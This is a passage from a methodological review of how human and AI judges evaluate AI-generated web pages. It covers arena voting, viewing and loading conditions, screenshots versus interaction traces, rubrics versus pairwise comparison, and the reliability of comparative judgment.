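Repeating a prompt doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a model can write a different page each time. The arena would have to show the same two finished pages to a second person. Arena already stores each result and lets users share it through a link, so it could collect second votes for a sample of pairs. Its announcement of Code Arena lists inter-rater reliability among the statistics behind the scores but gives no value.

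### What goes into one vote

Arena expects voters to consider functionality (whether the app works), usability and fidelity to the request, as well as "design, taste, and aesthetics". Each voter combines these into one answer. If one bakery page looks better but its order button doesn't work, some voters will choose it for its looks and others will choose the page with the working button. The recorded votes don't show which consideration decided them. *Text Arena (Coding)*, a description of the ranking by the research organization Epoch AI, attributes success to anything that helps a model make an appealing app that works as the user intended.

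Broken output was common in the early data. Arena attributed many of the "both bad" votes to code that would not compile or that called software libraries that didn't exist. A model that fails this way can lose for reasons unrelated to taste. Suppose both pages were broken in 9% of comparisons, half the "both bad" share, and that each page broke independently with the same probability. Each page would then have had a 30% chance of being broken, and exactly one page would have been broken in 42% of comparisons. The true figure was probably lower, since failures cluster on hard requests and in weak models, but even a much lower figure would mean that many early votes had an obvious winner regardless of how the pages looked. Newer models are likely to break fewer pages.

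Speed may also affect votes. Code Arena shows the apps as the models build them, so voters can see which one is ready first. Arena records how long each model took for every vote, so it could test whether slow models lose more often than the quality of their finished pages would predict.

Of everything that shapes a vote, the voter's own request is the hardest for an outside panel to reproduce. Someone who asked for a "simple" booking page knows whether that meant few colors or few steps, while a hired designer has to guess. The voter is therefore a better judge of whether the page met the need behind the request, though not necessarily of whether it would suit anyone else. Voters who clicked on a sample prompt had no such need, so this advantage is weaker in a large part of the early data.

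Many requests are not mainly about visual design. Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts into seven overlapping categories. Designs based on a known product or site were the most common, at about 29%, and simulations made up about 15%. One user asked for a chess game with legal moves, checkmate detection and a move history. A voter who finds that the game allows an illegal move may give little weight to how the game looks.

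Model rankings differ between these categories. GPT-5.5 was especially strong in games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out in marketing sites and consumer products. An overall ranking therefore depends on what people request. Suppose a model wins 60% of votes on marketing sites and 45% on games. If games make up two thirds of requests and marketing sites the rest, it wins half of all votes. If games fall to half of requests, its win rate rises to 52.5%, a gain of about 17 rating points, although neither the model nor the voters have changed. Arena reports that games and simulations have lost share to business sites and other practical applications.

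### Who votes, and what they can see

Arena describes its voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose to take part, and some probably vote far more often than others. A person who uses an arena to compare coding models may care more about a working feature than a bakery's customers would. As with any panel, collecting more votes would not make this group more like the public.

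A more basic concern for Design Arena is whether its voters are people. When the site launched in 2025, grace77 wrote for the company in *Launch HN* that visitors might have to pass a captcha, a test meant to keep out bots. A captcha can't check whether a visitor looked carefully at both pages. Arena goes a little further by requiring voters to open both previews, but they can still open a preview without trying the page.

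Jung and colleagues also object that people in crowd voting follow the votes they can already see. They cite a 2013 experiment by Lev Muchnik and colleagues in which a single early upvote raised a post's final score by about 25%. This objection is serious for a public gallery with visible scores, but much weaker for WebDev Arena and Design Arena, where voters see neither earlier votes nor the models' names. Voters could still follow the crowd indirectly if they recognize a model by its usual colors or layout and favor it because of its reputation.

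Position can also influence votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two hidden models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both effects on its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards, but the changelog doesn't list the web leaderboard among them. In the early WebDev Arena data, the left and right options won almost equally often, so a general preference for the left probably had little effect there.

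### Choosing the best of many variants

Arena lets AI companies test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, objected that some companies privately tested many variants and published only the scores they liked. This can raise a score even if no variant is better than the others. With 1,000 votes, the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a company tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and reports the highest score, that score will on average be about 17 points too high.

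Arena replied that the effect is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. A simple calculation for 50 equal variants gives about 14 points, so Arena's estimate is plausible. New votes do remove a gain that comes from luck, because they arrive after the company has chosen a variant. Until they arrive, an 11-point gain is more than half the gap between the top two web models in December.

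Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several variants. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score appears. If some of those votes were cast before the model's release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. This deals with the inflated score if readers notice the mark.

Arena also argued that testing helps companies find their best model, as a good benchmark should. That is true if arena voters want the same things as the people who will use the model. But a company that repeatedly picks the variant with the most votes will also favor whatever appeals to these particular voters in a short comparison. More votes from the same population can't correct this, because those voters prefer the same features. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies and shares conversation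 data from tests of unreleased models with the companies that made them.

For some style effects, Arena makes a statistical correction that it calls style control. It adds measured features of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (rating of A − rating of B) + γ × (feature of A − feature of B)

Here the ratings are on the natural-log scale, and γ measures how much the feature attracts votes. If voters favor emotionally expressive answers, for example, γ accounts for that preference, and the ratings compare the models as if their answers were equally expressive. Arena has studied this feature for text, after noticing that newer chat models seemed more expressive than older ones.

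The correction is harder to justify for websites. An analyst can try to separate the information in a written answer from its presentation, but on a web page, presentation is much of what voters are supposed to judge. If pages with large animated headers win more votes, a ranking that controls for animation would treat this preference as a bias, although some visitors may just like animation. Whether to control for animation depends on what the ranking is for and cannot be decided from the votes alone.

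### Blind votes from invited experts

*UI-Bench* keeps the arena format but controls who votes and what they compare. GPT-5 wrote 30 client briefs, and ten AI website builders each produced a site for every brief. The voters were 194 invited professionals, who cast 4,075 votes on pairs of sites. They didn't know which tool had made each site, saw the two sites in random positions, and had to view each full page before voting. They answered one question, with no "tie" option: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

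This question removes some of the mix of reasons behind arena votes, but a professional may still reject a site because it looks unfinished, would take too long to fix or would displease a typical client. The experts also had some choice in how much they took part. Jung and colleagues asked each expert for 60 votes and received 21 on average.

The tools were rated with TrueSkill, which keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each competitor and updates both after every vote. Orchids came first with a rating of 30.12, but its 95% interval, from 26.61 to 33.55, overlaps the intervals of the tools ranked second to eighth. The win rates look more decisive. Orchids won 67.5% of its comparisons and second-placed Figma Make won 57.1%, each with a margin of error of about three points if the votes were independent.

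The published intervals are probably too wide. Each tool's overall rating is the mean of its ratings on 30 briefs. A tool had about 27 comparisons per brief, which with TrueSkill's standard settings leaves an uncertainty of about 1.6 in its rating for that brief. Averaging over 30 briefs should reduce this to about 0.3, but Jung and colleagues report about 1.7 for the overall ratings. If the intervals are too wide, the experts did prefer Orchids for these briefs, and the intervals overlap because of how they were calculated. Other briefs might give a different order, and Figma Make received shortened briefs because of a limit on input length. For tools as close as Same.new (23.57) and Base44 (23.47), even the narrower intervals would not show which ranks higher.

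Unlike the public arenas, *UI-Bench* has several votes on many of its pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs for each brief, or 1,350 in all, and each pair has three votes on average. Those votes could give a rough estimate of agreement among the experts, but the leaderboard reports only ratings, their uncertainty and win rates.

In *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked designers a similar question to compare Design Anything, their system for directing AI models through large design projects, with rival systems. Twelve designers made 1,019 blind judgments on 185 tasks, which ranged from app interfaces to packaging and architecture. For each judgment, they saw two complete sets of work and chose the one they would rather hand to the client, or answered "approximately equal".

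Design Anything won 51% of judgments against JarvisHub, lost 37% and tied 12%, with both systems running on the same language model. Ren and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, which gives Design Anything 57%. Excluding ties would give 58%, so the choice hardly matters for this ranking. It does matter for labels on individual pairs, because half a win for each side records that the designer saw no clear winner, while a forced choice would have recorded a preference. Unlike WebDev Arena's four answers, "approximately equal" doesn't distinguish two good results from two bad ones.

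Ren and colleagues calculated their uncertainty intervals by repeatedly resampling both tasks and designers. This allows for the possibility that one designer's votes share a personal taste, which a calculation treating the 1,019 votes as independent would ignore. A second designer also judged some of the tasks, but the protocol description gives no figure for how often the two agreed.

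## How does the way a page is shown change the verdict?

Raters can disagree about two designs because they haven't seen the same thing. Visitors to Code Arena use working websites. In a set of their votes published with *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which excludes anyone who took less than a minute, half of the voters took more than three minutes. The designers in *DesignPref* spent about nine seconds on a pair of screens. Studies also differ in the size of the window, whether the buttons work and what question they ask. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these conditions in experiments, but the case for controlling others rests on reasoning.

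### Judgments in a twentieth of a second

Gitte Lindgaard and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on viewing time in 2006. *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites* (Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues, 2012) reviews them. In the first experiment, 22 people rated the appeal of 100 web pages twice, each time after half a second, and the pages' average ratings in the two rounds correlated at 0.97. In later experiments, average ratings after half a second correlated at 0.98 with those after unlimited viewing and at 0.97 with those after 50 milliseconds.

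These correlations are between average ratings, and when the same people rate twice, their private tastes also raise the correlation. If a quarter of the variation in ratings were shared taste, half private taste and a quarter error, two rounds of averages from the same 22 people would correlate at 0.96. Yet two individuals would put a random pair of pages in the same order only 58% of the time. The experiments therefore show that a longer look hardly changes which pages a group likes on average, but not that the people in the group agree with each other.

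The evidence is mixed on whether individuals rate pages consistently. In a 2009 study that Tuch and colleagues summarize, 64 people rated the trustworthiness of 50 sites twice, seeing each site for 50 milliseconds each time. The average ratings correlated significantly, but only about half of the participants were consistent. In 2011, Lindgaard's group had 48 people rate appeal, trustworthiness and usability, and found high consistency in both individual and average ratings.

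Tuch and colleagues tested which properties of a page affect such fast judgments. They selected company home pages that differed in visual complexity and prototypicality, meaning how closely a page resembles a typical company site. In their first experiment, 59 people rated 119 pages from 1 (ugly) to 9 (beautiful), with separate groups seeing each page for 50, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. A pattern of random dots followed each page, because an image otherwise lingers in perception for about 250 milliseconds. In the second experiment, 82 people rated 80 pages shown for shorter times. The table shows differences in mean rating.

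| Experiment and viewing time | Typical minus unusual (simple pages) | Simple minus complex (typical pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 17 ms | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Second, 33 ms | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Second, 50 ms | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| First, 50 ms | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| First, 500 ms | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| First, 1,000 ms | 1.67 | 1.44 |

Viewers preferred simple, typical pages at every viewing time. The advantage of typical pages roughly tripled between 17 and 33 milliseconds, perhaps because viewers must compare a page with others they remember. It grew further in the first experiment, but not by a statistically significant amount. Rotshuizen (2018), in *First Impression Website Attractiveness*, found the same two preferences when people saw two pages together for 50 or 500 milliseconds and chose the more attractive one.

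Tuch and colleagues picked pages that differed sharply in how simple and how typical they were. Two generated bakery pages may both be simple and typical, and differ only in spacing, small type or the wording of a headline, which nobody can take in at a glance. A short look is probably enough to tell a tidy page from a cluttered one, but these experiments don't show that it is reliable for close pairs.

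### Screenshots and working pages

People can judge a page's looks from a screenshot, but not how well the page works. Thielsch (2015) tested this in *Expected usability is not a valid indicator of experienced usability*, with 57 students and ten German websites. The students rated each site's usability after seeing a screenshot for 50 milliseconds, half a second and ten seconds. They then used the live site to answer a question, and rated its usability again and then its looks.

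| Usability rating | Correlation with usability after use | Correlation with looks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, 50 ms | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Screenshot, 500 ms | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Screenshot, 10 s | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| After using the site | – | 0.05 |

If these averages are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.19 means that ratings made after ten seconds with a screenshot would put two sites in the same order as actual use about 56% of the time. They would match the order of the sites' looks about 82% of the time. Comparing mean ratings would not have revealed a problem, because the mean stayed between 3.76 and 3.82 on a six-point scale in all four conditions.

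With only ten sites, the 95% interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.50 to 0.73, so the averages alone can't rule out a useful link. The data from individual students are more convincing. A typical student's ratings from screenshots had almost no correlation with task performance, while ratings after use had a correlation of −0.61 with task time.

These misleading ratings can still be very consistent. Thielsch cites the 2011 experiment by Lindgaard's group, in which average usability ratings after a 50-millisecond view correlated at 0.92 between rounds. A benchmark that labels usability from screenshots could therefore have reliable labels that mostly measure looks.

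Using a system doesn't always weaken the influence of its looks. Craft, Cairns and colleagues found that ratings of looks were strongly linked to ratings of usability both before and after use, but found no link between looks and performance. In both studies, looks were a poor guide to how well people could use a system.

AI judges also do worse with only a screenshot. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI judges with labels from experts who had used live pages. The judges matched 59% to 62% of the labels when they saw only each page's opening screenshot, and 66% to 70% when they also had the code. *PerceptUI* (2026) reports low agreement with the same labels for every judge that saw only images, and attributes part of the gap to task satisfaction and interaction, which a static image cannot fully show.

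Benchmarks differ in what the judge sees. *WebViSE* (2026) compares three of them. The judge in WebGen-Bench receives a list of actions and the final screenshots, while the judge in MiniAppBench operates the page and inspects its code. Cookie-Bench supplies a video, error messages and the source code, among other evidence. This difference alone could lead to different scores for the same page on the three benchmarks.

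### What interaction adds

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* measures how much a recording of a page in use improves predictions of human votes. The recordings come from computer-use agents, programs that operate software by clicking and typing. Each recording, which Chi and colleagues call an interaction trace, contains the successive screenshots, the agent's actions and, if a language model chose those actions, its reasoning.

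The agent sees the page in a window of 1,280 by 800 pixels and can take up to 30 steps. Chi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing those steps:

- In iterative use, a language model looks at the current screenshot, chooses an action, sees the result and then chooses again. This lets it respond to an unexpected menu or error, but every step requires another call to the model.
- In one-shot use, the model sees only the first screenshot and the source code, and plans the whole sequence in advance. This is cheaper, but the plan can fail if the page behaves unexpectedly.
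- In random use, a simple program picks among the visible links, buttons and text fields, and sometimes scrolls. It needs no language model but copes badly with games, where the useful actions are hard to list.

A game character could die before the model responds, so the software freezes the game between actions and runs it for about half a second with each one.

An AI judge then received the original request, both pages' code, a full-page screenshot of each and the two traces. It judged every pair twice, with the pages swapped, because AI judges can favor a position. The test set contained 6,858 votes from July 2026. Chi and colleagues had removed ties, pages that failed to build, nearly identical pairs, and votes cast after less than one minute or more than ten. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and iterative traces, the results were:

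| Evidence | Match with human votes |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, screenshot and interaction trace | 69.1% |

Adding the trace to the screenshot gained 1.5 percentage points, or about 100 of the 6,858 votes. A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with either kind of visual evidence. Gains were largest for simulations (2.8 points on average) and games (1.7 points). The trace significantly improved on the screenshot in 14 of 28 combinations of page type and judge or reward model, and did worse in one.

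These gains probably understate how much a screenshot leaves out, because the judge could already infer a good deal about behavior from the code. In a separate experiment, Chi and colleagues trained reward models that couldn't see the code and tested them on 3,327 pairs of games. A model that saw only the first frame matched 64.4% of votes, compared with 67.8% for four frames and 69.3% for 26. Sharper screenshots hardly helped, because the missing information was mostly about what happens next.

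A game can look finished in a screenshot even though the player falls through the platforms or the animation doesn't match the movement. Chi and colleagues tested AI judges on lists of game requirements that human annotators had checked. The strongest model caught 71.1% of the broken requirements when it could play the game and 63.0% when it could only inspect the code. It recognized about nine in ten working requirements either way.

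Poor interaction can mislead a judge. When Chi and colleagues replaced the recordings of games with ones made by a weaker agent, agreement with human votes fell by about three points. A weaker agent may never reach the part of a game that decided the vote.

These results all concern AI judges. The human voters all used live pages, so the data can't show how many would have voted differently after seeing only screenshots. Measuring this would require randomly assigning people to see either screenshots or live versions of the same pair. The difference might well exceed 1.5 points, especially since Chi and colleagues had removed the pages that failed to build.

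### Windows, missing parts and loading

A window 800 pixels high shows only a fifth of a page that is 4,000 pixels long. If a bakery page has a handsome opening photograph and a broken order form further down, a rater who never scrolls will judge only the photograph. *UI-Bench* has a full-view rule for this reason. Shrinking the whole page to fit the window creates another problem, because 16-pixel text would be only about three pixels high.

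Tuch and colleagues summarize an experiment suggesting that the lost detail matters. In 2010, Meinald Thielsch and Gerrit Hirschfeld had 91 people rate filtered screenshots. When the screenshots kept only fine detail, ratings of both looks and usability closely matched those of the originals. Blurred versions, which kept the overall layout, gave no useful information about usability.

Width matters because many pages rearrange themselves to fit the available space. Raters may prefer a page on a desktop but reject it on a phone if its menu covers the text there. Jung and colleagues judged only desktop layouts and warn that their results may not apply to mobile ones. A side-by-side display can also change the layout by accident. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, designers used two live sites next to each other, each in its own frame. In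 a window 1,440 pixels wide, this arrangement would leave at most 720 pixels for each site, so pages that switch layouts at 768 pixels, a common threshold, would appear in their narrow versions.

A page that loads images or fonts from elsewhere may appear without them. Peng and colleagues asked raters to disregard missing images, but this may be hard because a missing photograph also changes the page's colors and leaves a hole in the layout. A missing font can change line breaks and push a button out of view. This does more harm to a page with an unusual typeface than to one that uses a font already on the rater's computer.

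Slow loading can cause the same faults temporarily, and a screenshot taken too early preserves them. Voters may also hold a long wait against the model that produced the better page. A label for visual quality should therefore come from finished pages, shown only when both are ready. If the benchmark also measures speed, speed should have its own label. These recommendations about width, missing files and loading are based on reasoning.

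### Sides, requests and questions

Most of the evidence on how left–right placement affects human raters comes from arena votes. The two sides won almost equally often in the early WebDev Arena data, but Arena later found that voters preferred the left answer in some text comparisons. The effect on website votes may be small, but it could still matter when two pages are closely matched.

Raters also need to know what a page is for. Tuch and colleagues describe two experiments from 2009, with 125 and 115 participants, in which people's early ratings of web pages matched their later ones more closely when they were given a context. Peng and colleagues showed human raters a description beside every pair of screens. But their instructions for an AI judge made the description optional, so the judge may have had less information than the raters whose choices it was meant to predict.

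Outside raters who can see the original request may still not know everything its author had in mind. Li and colleagues had two experts rejudge 100 pairs from WebDev Arena, using live pages that the team had deployed in one common environment. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with each other 91% of the time but with the original voters only 77% of the time. The experts may have missed what the voters wanted, applied different standards or seen slightly different pages, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

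Code Arena also lets voters view the source code, according to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*. Someone who reads the code may reward a clean program, or notice a fault that would take several minutes to find by clicking. That makes sense for a coding benchmark. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) likewise collects human votes on code that has been run. For a label of visual quality, it seems better to hide the code, although this too is an inference.

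The wording of the question may change both which page wins and how much the judges agree. Jung and colleagues chose "deliver to a client" over "like" to limit the influence of personal taste, but didn't test the two wordings against each other. The client question could also raise agreement because designers are all guessing at someone else's taste, and may make the same safe guess even if their own preferences differ. In that case, higher agreement wouldn't show that the winning page was better.

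Giving raters a task can also change their standards. Human Factors International describes an experiment in which people who had to search for something rated all four types of screen lower than people who explored freely did. If a task lowered every page's rating equally, it would not change which page wins a pairwise comparison. But it could reverse the result if one page's search works badly.

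### Random disagreement and false agreement

An uncontrolled viewing condition lowers agreement if it differs between raters, but it can raise agreement if it misleads all of them in the same way. Suppose 75% of designers prefer bakery page A when its photograph loads, but only 10% do when the photograph is missing.

| What the designers see | Share choosing A | Two designers agree |
|---|---|---|
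| Everyone sees the photograph | 75% | 62.5% |
| A random half see it | 42.5% | 51% |
| Nobody sees it | 10% | 82% |

In the middle row, some of the disagreement comes from differences between the designers' browsers rather than their tastes. Adding raters would make the 42.5% more precise but wouldn't remove those differences. In the bottom row, agreement is highest but the winner is wrong, and a second panel would make the same mistake if it saw the same faulty screenshot.

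Placement has a similar effect. Suppose one vote in five goes to the page on the left regardless of quality, and the other votes split evenly. If A is always on the left, it will win 60% of votes and appear to be the better page. If each page is on the left half the time, A will win 50%. The bias then no longer favors either page, but it still adds noise, which would turn a true 80–20 split into 74–26.

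### A protocol for one pair

Suppose a benchmark needs 20 designers to decide which of two pages would serve a bakery's customers better on a desktop computer. The table gives one reasonable procedure and the support for each part.

| Action | Condition | What to do | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Files | Store images and fonts with both pages, and check that everything loads | Reasoning |
| Fix | Window | Show each page at 1,280 by 800 pixels in its own tab; test phone width separately | Reasoning |
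| Fix | Interaction | Use live pages, and have designers find the opening hours and start an order | Experiments with people and AI judges |
| Fix | Viewing | Require a full scroll of both pages, then set no time limit | Reasoning; the short-exposure experiments used very different pages |
| Fix | Loading | Open the tabs only when both pages are ready | Reasoning |
| Fix | Request | Show the same request to everyone | Experiments on context |
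| Fix | Code | Hide it | Reasoning |
| Fix | Question | Ask everyone which page they would deliver to the bakery | Reasoning |
| Randomize | Position | Put page A in the left tab for ten designers chosen at random and in the right tab for the other ten | Arena votes |
| Record | Each session | Save the answer, tab order, browser, window size, loading errors, actions and time on each page | Needed to check the other conditions |

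Recorded response times can identify people who barely looked, but a quick answer doesn't prove a strong preference. When Tuch and colleagues examined participants separately, only 18% to 28% showed the expected pattern of answering faster for very ugly or very beautiful pages.

The record of tab order lets us check whether position affected the votes. Suppose page A wins 12–8, with eight of ten votes when it was in the left tab and four of ten when it was in the right. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time, so this pair alone can't establish a position effect. If the same gap appeared across 100 pairs, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, and any pair whose pages weren't shown equally often on the left and right would need a correction.

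## Do rubrics make judges agree, and at what cost?

Two designers who see the same pages under the same conditions can still disagree because one is stricter or because they care about different things. In a holistic judgment, each designer decides how strict to be and what matters. A rubric is meant to settle both in advance by listing the criteria and sometimes fixing how many points each is worth. Raters with rubrics have agreed closely about whether a page contains and does what someone asked for, but there is much less evidence that rubrics make people agree about how a page looks.

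Comparisons of the two methods often change two things at once. A rubric divides the verdict into parts, and raters using one usually also score each page separately instead of comparing pages. One change can raise agreement while the other lowers it.

### One study with and without a rubric

The strongest result in favor of rubrics comes from *WebDevJudge*. Li and colleagues first had two annotators rejudge 100 WebDev Arena pairs without a rubric, answering "A", "B" or "tie". They then wrote rubrics by hand for 50 pairs, and two annotators judged those pairs with the rubrics as a reference. A third annotator judged the same 50 pairs with rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

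| Judgments compared | Pairs | Agreement, counting ties | Agreement, leaving ties out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, no rubric | 100 | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators and original voters, no rubric | 100 | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two annotators, hand-written rubrics | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Third annotator, model-written rubrics | 50 | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Each rubric is a tree for one request, with three main branches: intention (what the page is for), static quality (what is visible) and dynamic behavior (what happens when someone uses it). Each branch divides into narrower requirements, ending in yes-or-no questions called leaves. For the bakery, the leaves might ask whether the page sells baked goods, whether it lists the opening hours and whether a visitor can submit an order. The answers combine into a result for each branch and for the whole page. The model-written trees had about 30 leaves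 on average, roughly half of them on the static branch.

The rubrics mostly improved agreement on when to call a tie. Without a rubric, the annotators disagreed on 35 of 100 pairs. If "leaving ties out" means dropping every pair that either annotator called a tie, the two percentages imply that they chose opposite winners on at most six pairs. On the other 29 or more, one annotator chose a winner and the other called a tie. With hand-written rubrics, they disagreed on four of 50 pairs and chose opposite winners on at most two. Disagreements about ties fell from at least 29 per 100 pairs to about five. The small change in how often they chose opposite winners could easily be chance.

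Allowing ties makes a pairwise comparison depend on each rater's strictness again, because raters must decide how large a difference has to be before it counts. The designers in *DesignPref* had the same problem deciding what counted as "much better". Li and colleagues supplied guidelines with the rubrics. Under one, annotators had to name a winner whenever they could see an important difference. Under another, they used the rubric as a guide in difficult cases. If these guidelines already applied in the 50-pair trial, the rule about ties might explain much of the gain, and it requires only one sentence rather than a rubric tree.

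The overall rise of 27 percentage points is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 12 points. But the comparison was not controlled. The samples differed in size, the second set of pairs may have been easier, and the annotators may have improved with practice. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, with backgrounds in software engineering, and they presumably knew what the rubrics were for. A controlled test would give new annotators the same pairs with no guidance, only the rule about ties, or both the rule and a tree.

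Higher agreement also doesn't show that the labels came closer to what the original voters wanted, because Li and colleagues compared the original votes only with labels that annotators made without a rubric.

### Agreement about function and about looks

The rubric's leaves measure little of a page's visual quality. Li and colleagues ask for a list of visible elements in their prompt for the static branch, so a profile card becomes an image, a name and a short biography. A rater can check that all three are present without deciding whether they look good together, and a bakery page with clashing colors could pass every such check. The guidelines also prioritize function over looks unless the request was mainly about design. That is reasonable for a web development benchmark, but it means the 92% mostly measures agreement about completeness and function.

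Designers who score visual appearance with a rubric agree much less. In *AUV-Bench*, alpha was no higher than 0.431 for any aspect, even though the designers had definitions and example pages. In *TASTE*, asking about one aesthetic criterion at a time didn't raise agreement.

### Scoring or comparing

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same and changed only how the experts answered. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same five criteria.

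Kendall's W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, which correspond to average correlations of 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings. Comparisons produced higher agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective criteria such as artistic conception. An expert's ranking on one criterion used 612 comparisons but 50 scores, which should make the ranking from comparisons more stable. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments.

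Comparisons lack an absolute standard, so Zhao and colleagues converted the rankings into scores from 1 to 5, using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points. Two conversion methods gave nearly identical results with these fixed points and considerably different results without them. A design benchmark could do the same with a few pages that nearly everyone scores as a 2 or a 4.

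Another study, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changed both the form of the answer and the division into criteria. Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to evaluate documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The model had been instructed to make each document "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in precision, nuance and four other qualities. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with a rubric that legal experts had written or compared them in pairs. Yang and colleagues then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

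| Method | Correlation with intended order, judgments pooled | Individual judgments matching intended order | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.908 | 66.9% | 1.9 minutes |
| Rubric | 0.150 | 54.2% | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single lawyer, because they pool about 17 judgments per task for each pair of quality levels. If each judgment is right 67% of the time and the judgments are independent, the majority of 17 judgments is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

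When Yang and colleagues used rubrics to compare documents of different intended quality, one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Most of the criteria they examined concerned completeness, and two documents can both cover a point though one covers it better. Similarly, two bakery pages can both earn the point for having an order button, even if one button is much easier to find.

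But the lawyers may partly have been choosing the longer document, since the document of higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent document would win 57.0% of comparisons at equal length, the average of the two rates. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments.

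Yang and colleagues caution that preferring longer legal analyses isn't necessarily a bias, since they may contain more useful reasoning, and that the rewriting may have changed more than length. Still, holistic judgments can evidently respond to a conspicuous feature that a rubric would ignore. On a web page, that feature might be a large photograph or an animation. The study can't show which method makes lawyers agree more, because they rarely evaluated the same documents.

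### Comparative judgment in schools

Education researchers have debated the same choice for years. Comparative judgment, as they call it, ranks work using many pairwise comparisons. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, notes that marking students' work is little more than two centuries old. He presents comparative judgment as a way to get "extremely reliable results" from the holistic evaluation that came before marking.

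*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a large trial of the method on students' design work. In the trial, 28 judges, most of them teachers, made 3,416 comparisons among 357 portfolios, each recording seven hours of work on the same design task. A statistical model estimated each portfolio's strength from these comparisons, which were fewer than 6% of those possible. The spread of the strengths was 4.45 times their typical error, which gives a reliability of 1 − (1 / 4.45)² = 0.95.

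Having judges compare designs removes the effect of differences in their strictness, but not of differences in their priorities. A judge who values originality may still choose a different winner from one who values careful finish.

The 0.95 describes a pooled ranking, in which each portfolio was compared about 19 times, not one judge's verdict. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* examines whether the method's advantage comes from having many judgments of each piece, using 150 exam essays that examiners had both compared in pairs and scored with a mark scheme.

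Another objection is that adaptive pairing, in which software uses earlier results to match pieces of similar strength, can inflate reliability. Close matches are informative, and in the portfolio trial the software aimed for pairs in which the stronger portfolio had 2 to 1 odds of winning. But Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed with simulations that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

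For example, if every judge tosses a coin, some portfolios win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then matches them mainly with other early winners. They win about half of these later comparisons, the rate the model predicts for equally strong portfolios, so their ratings stay high. They seldom meet the early losers, so the gap between the two groups remains and looks like a real difference in quality.

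Comparing the rankings of two panels can reveal the problem. Kimbell reports a test by the International Baccalaureate and the software's developer, in which two teams judged the same essays. The reliability statistic was 0.95, but the teams' rankings correlated at only 0.64. If the scores are roughly normal, two rankings that correlate at 0.95 order a random pair the same way 90% of the time, compared with 72% at 0.64. Two studies of mathematics assessment found closer agreement, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 between teams and a reliability statistic of about 0.9.

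The developers later proposed keeping paired pieces further apart in estimated strength and requiring at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the statistic. Bramley told Kimbell that these settings would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth doing when random pairing is only somewhat slower. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), similar concerns led No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgment, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. A design benchmark with random pairs would avoid this problem, and a second panel would provide a check with either random or adaptive pairs.

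### Weights and missing criteria

A rubric that adds up points also has to say how much each criterion matters. When Li and colleagues had AI judges apply their trees, they gave intention a weight of 1, static quality 3 and dynamic behavior 2. Suppose both bakery pages satisfy the intention, and the other results are as follows:

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Static leaves passed | 90% | 70% |
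| Dynamic leaves passed | 60% | 80% |
| Total with weights 1, 3, 2 | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| Total with weights 1, 2, 3 | 76.7% | 80.0% |

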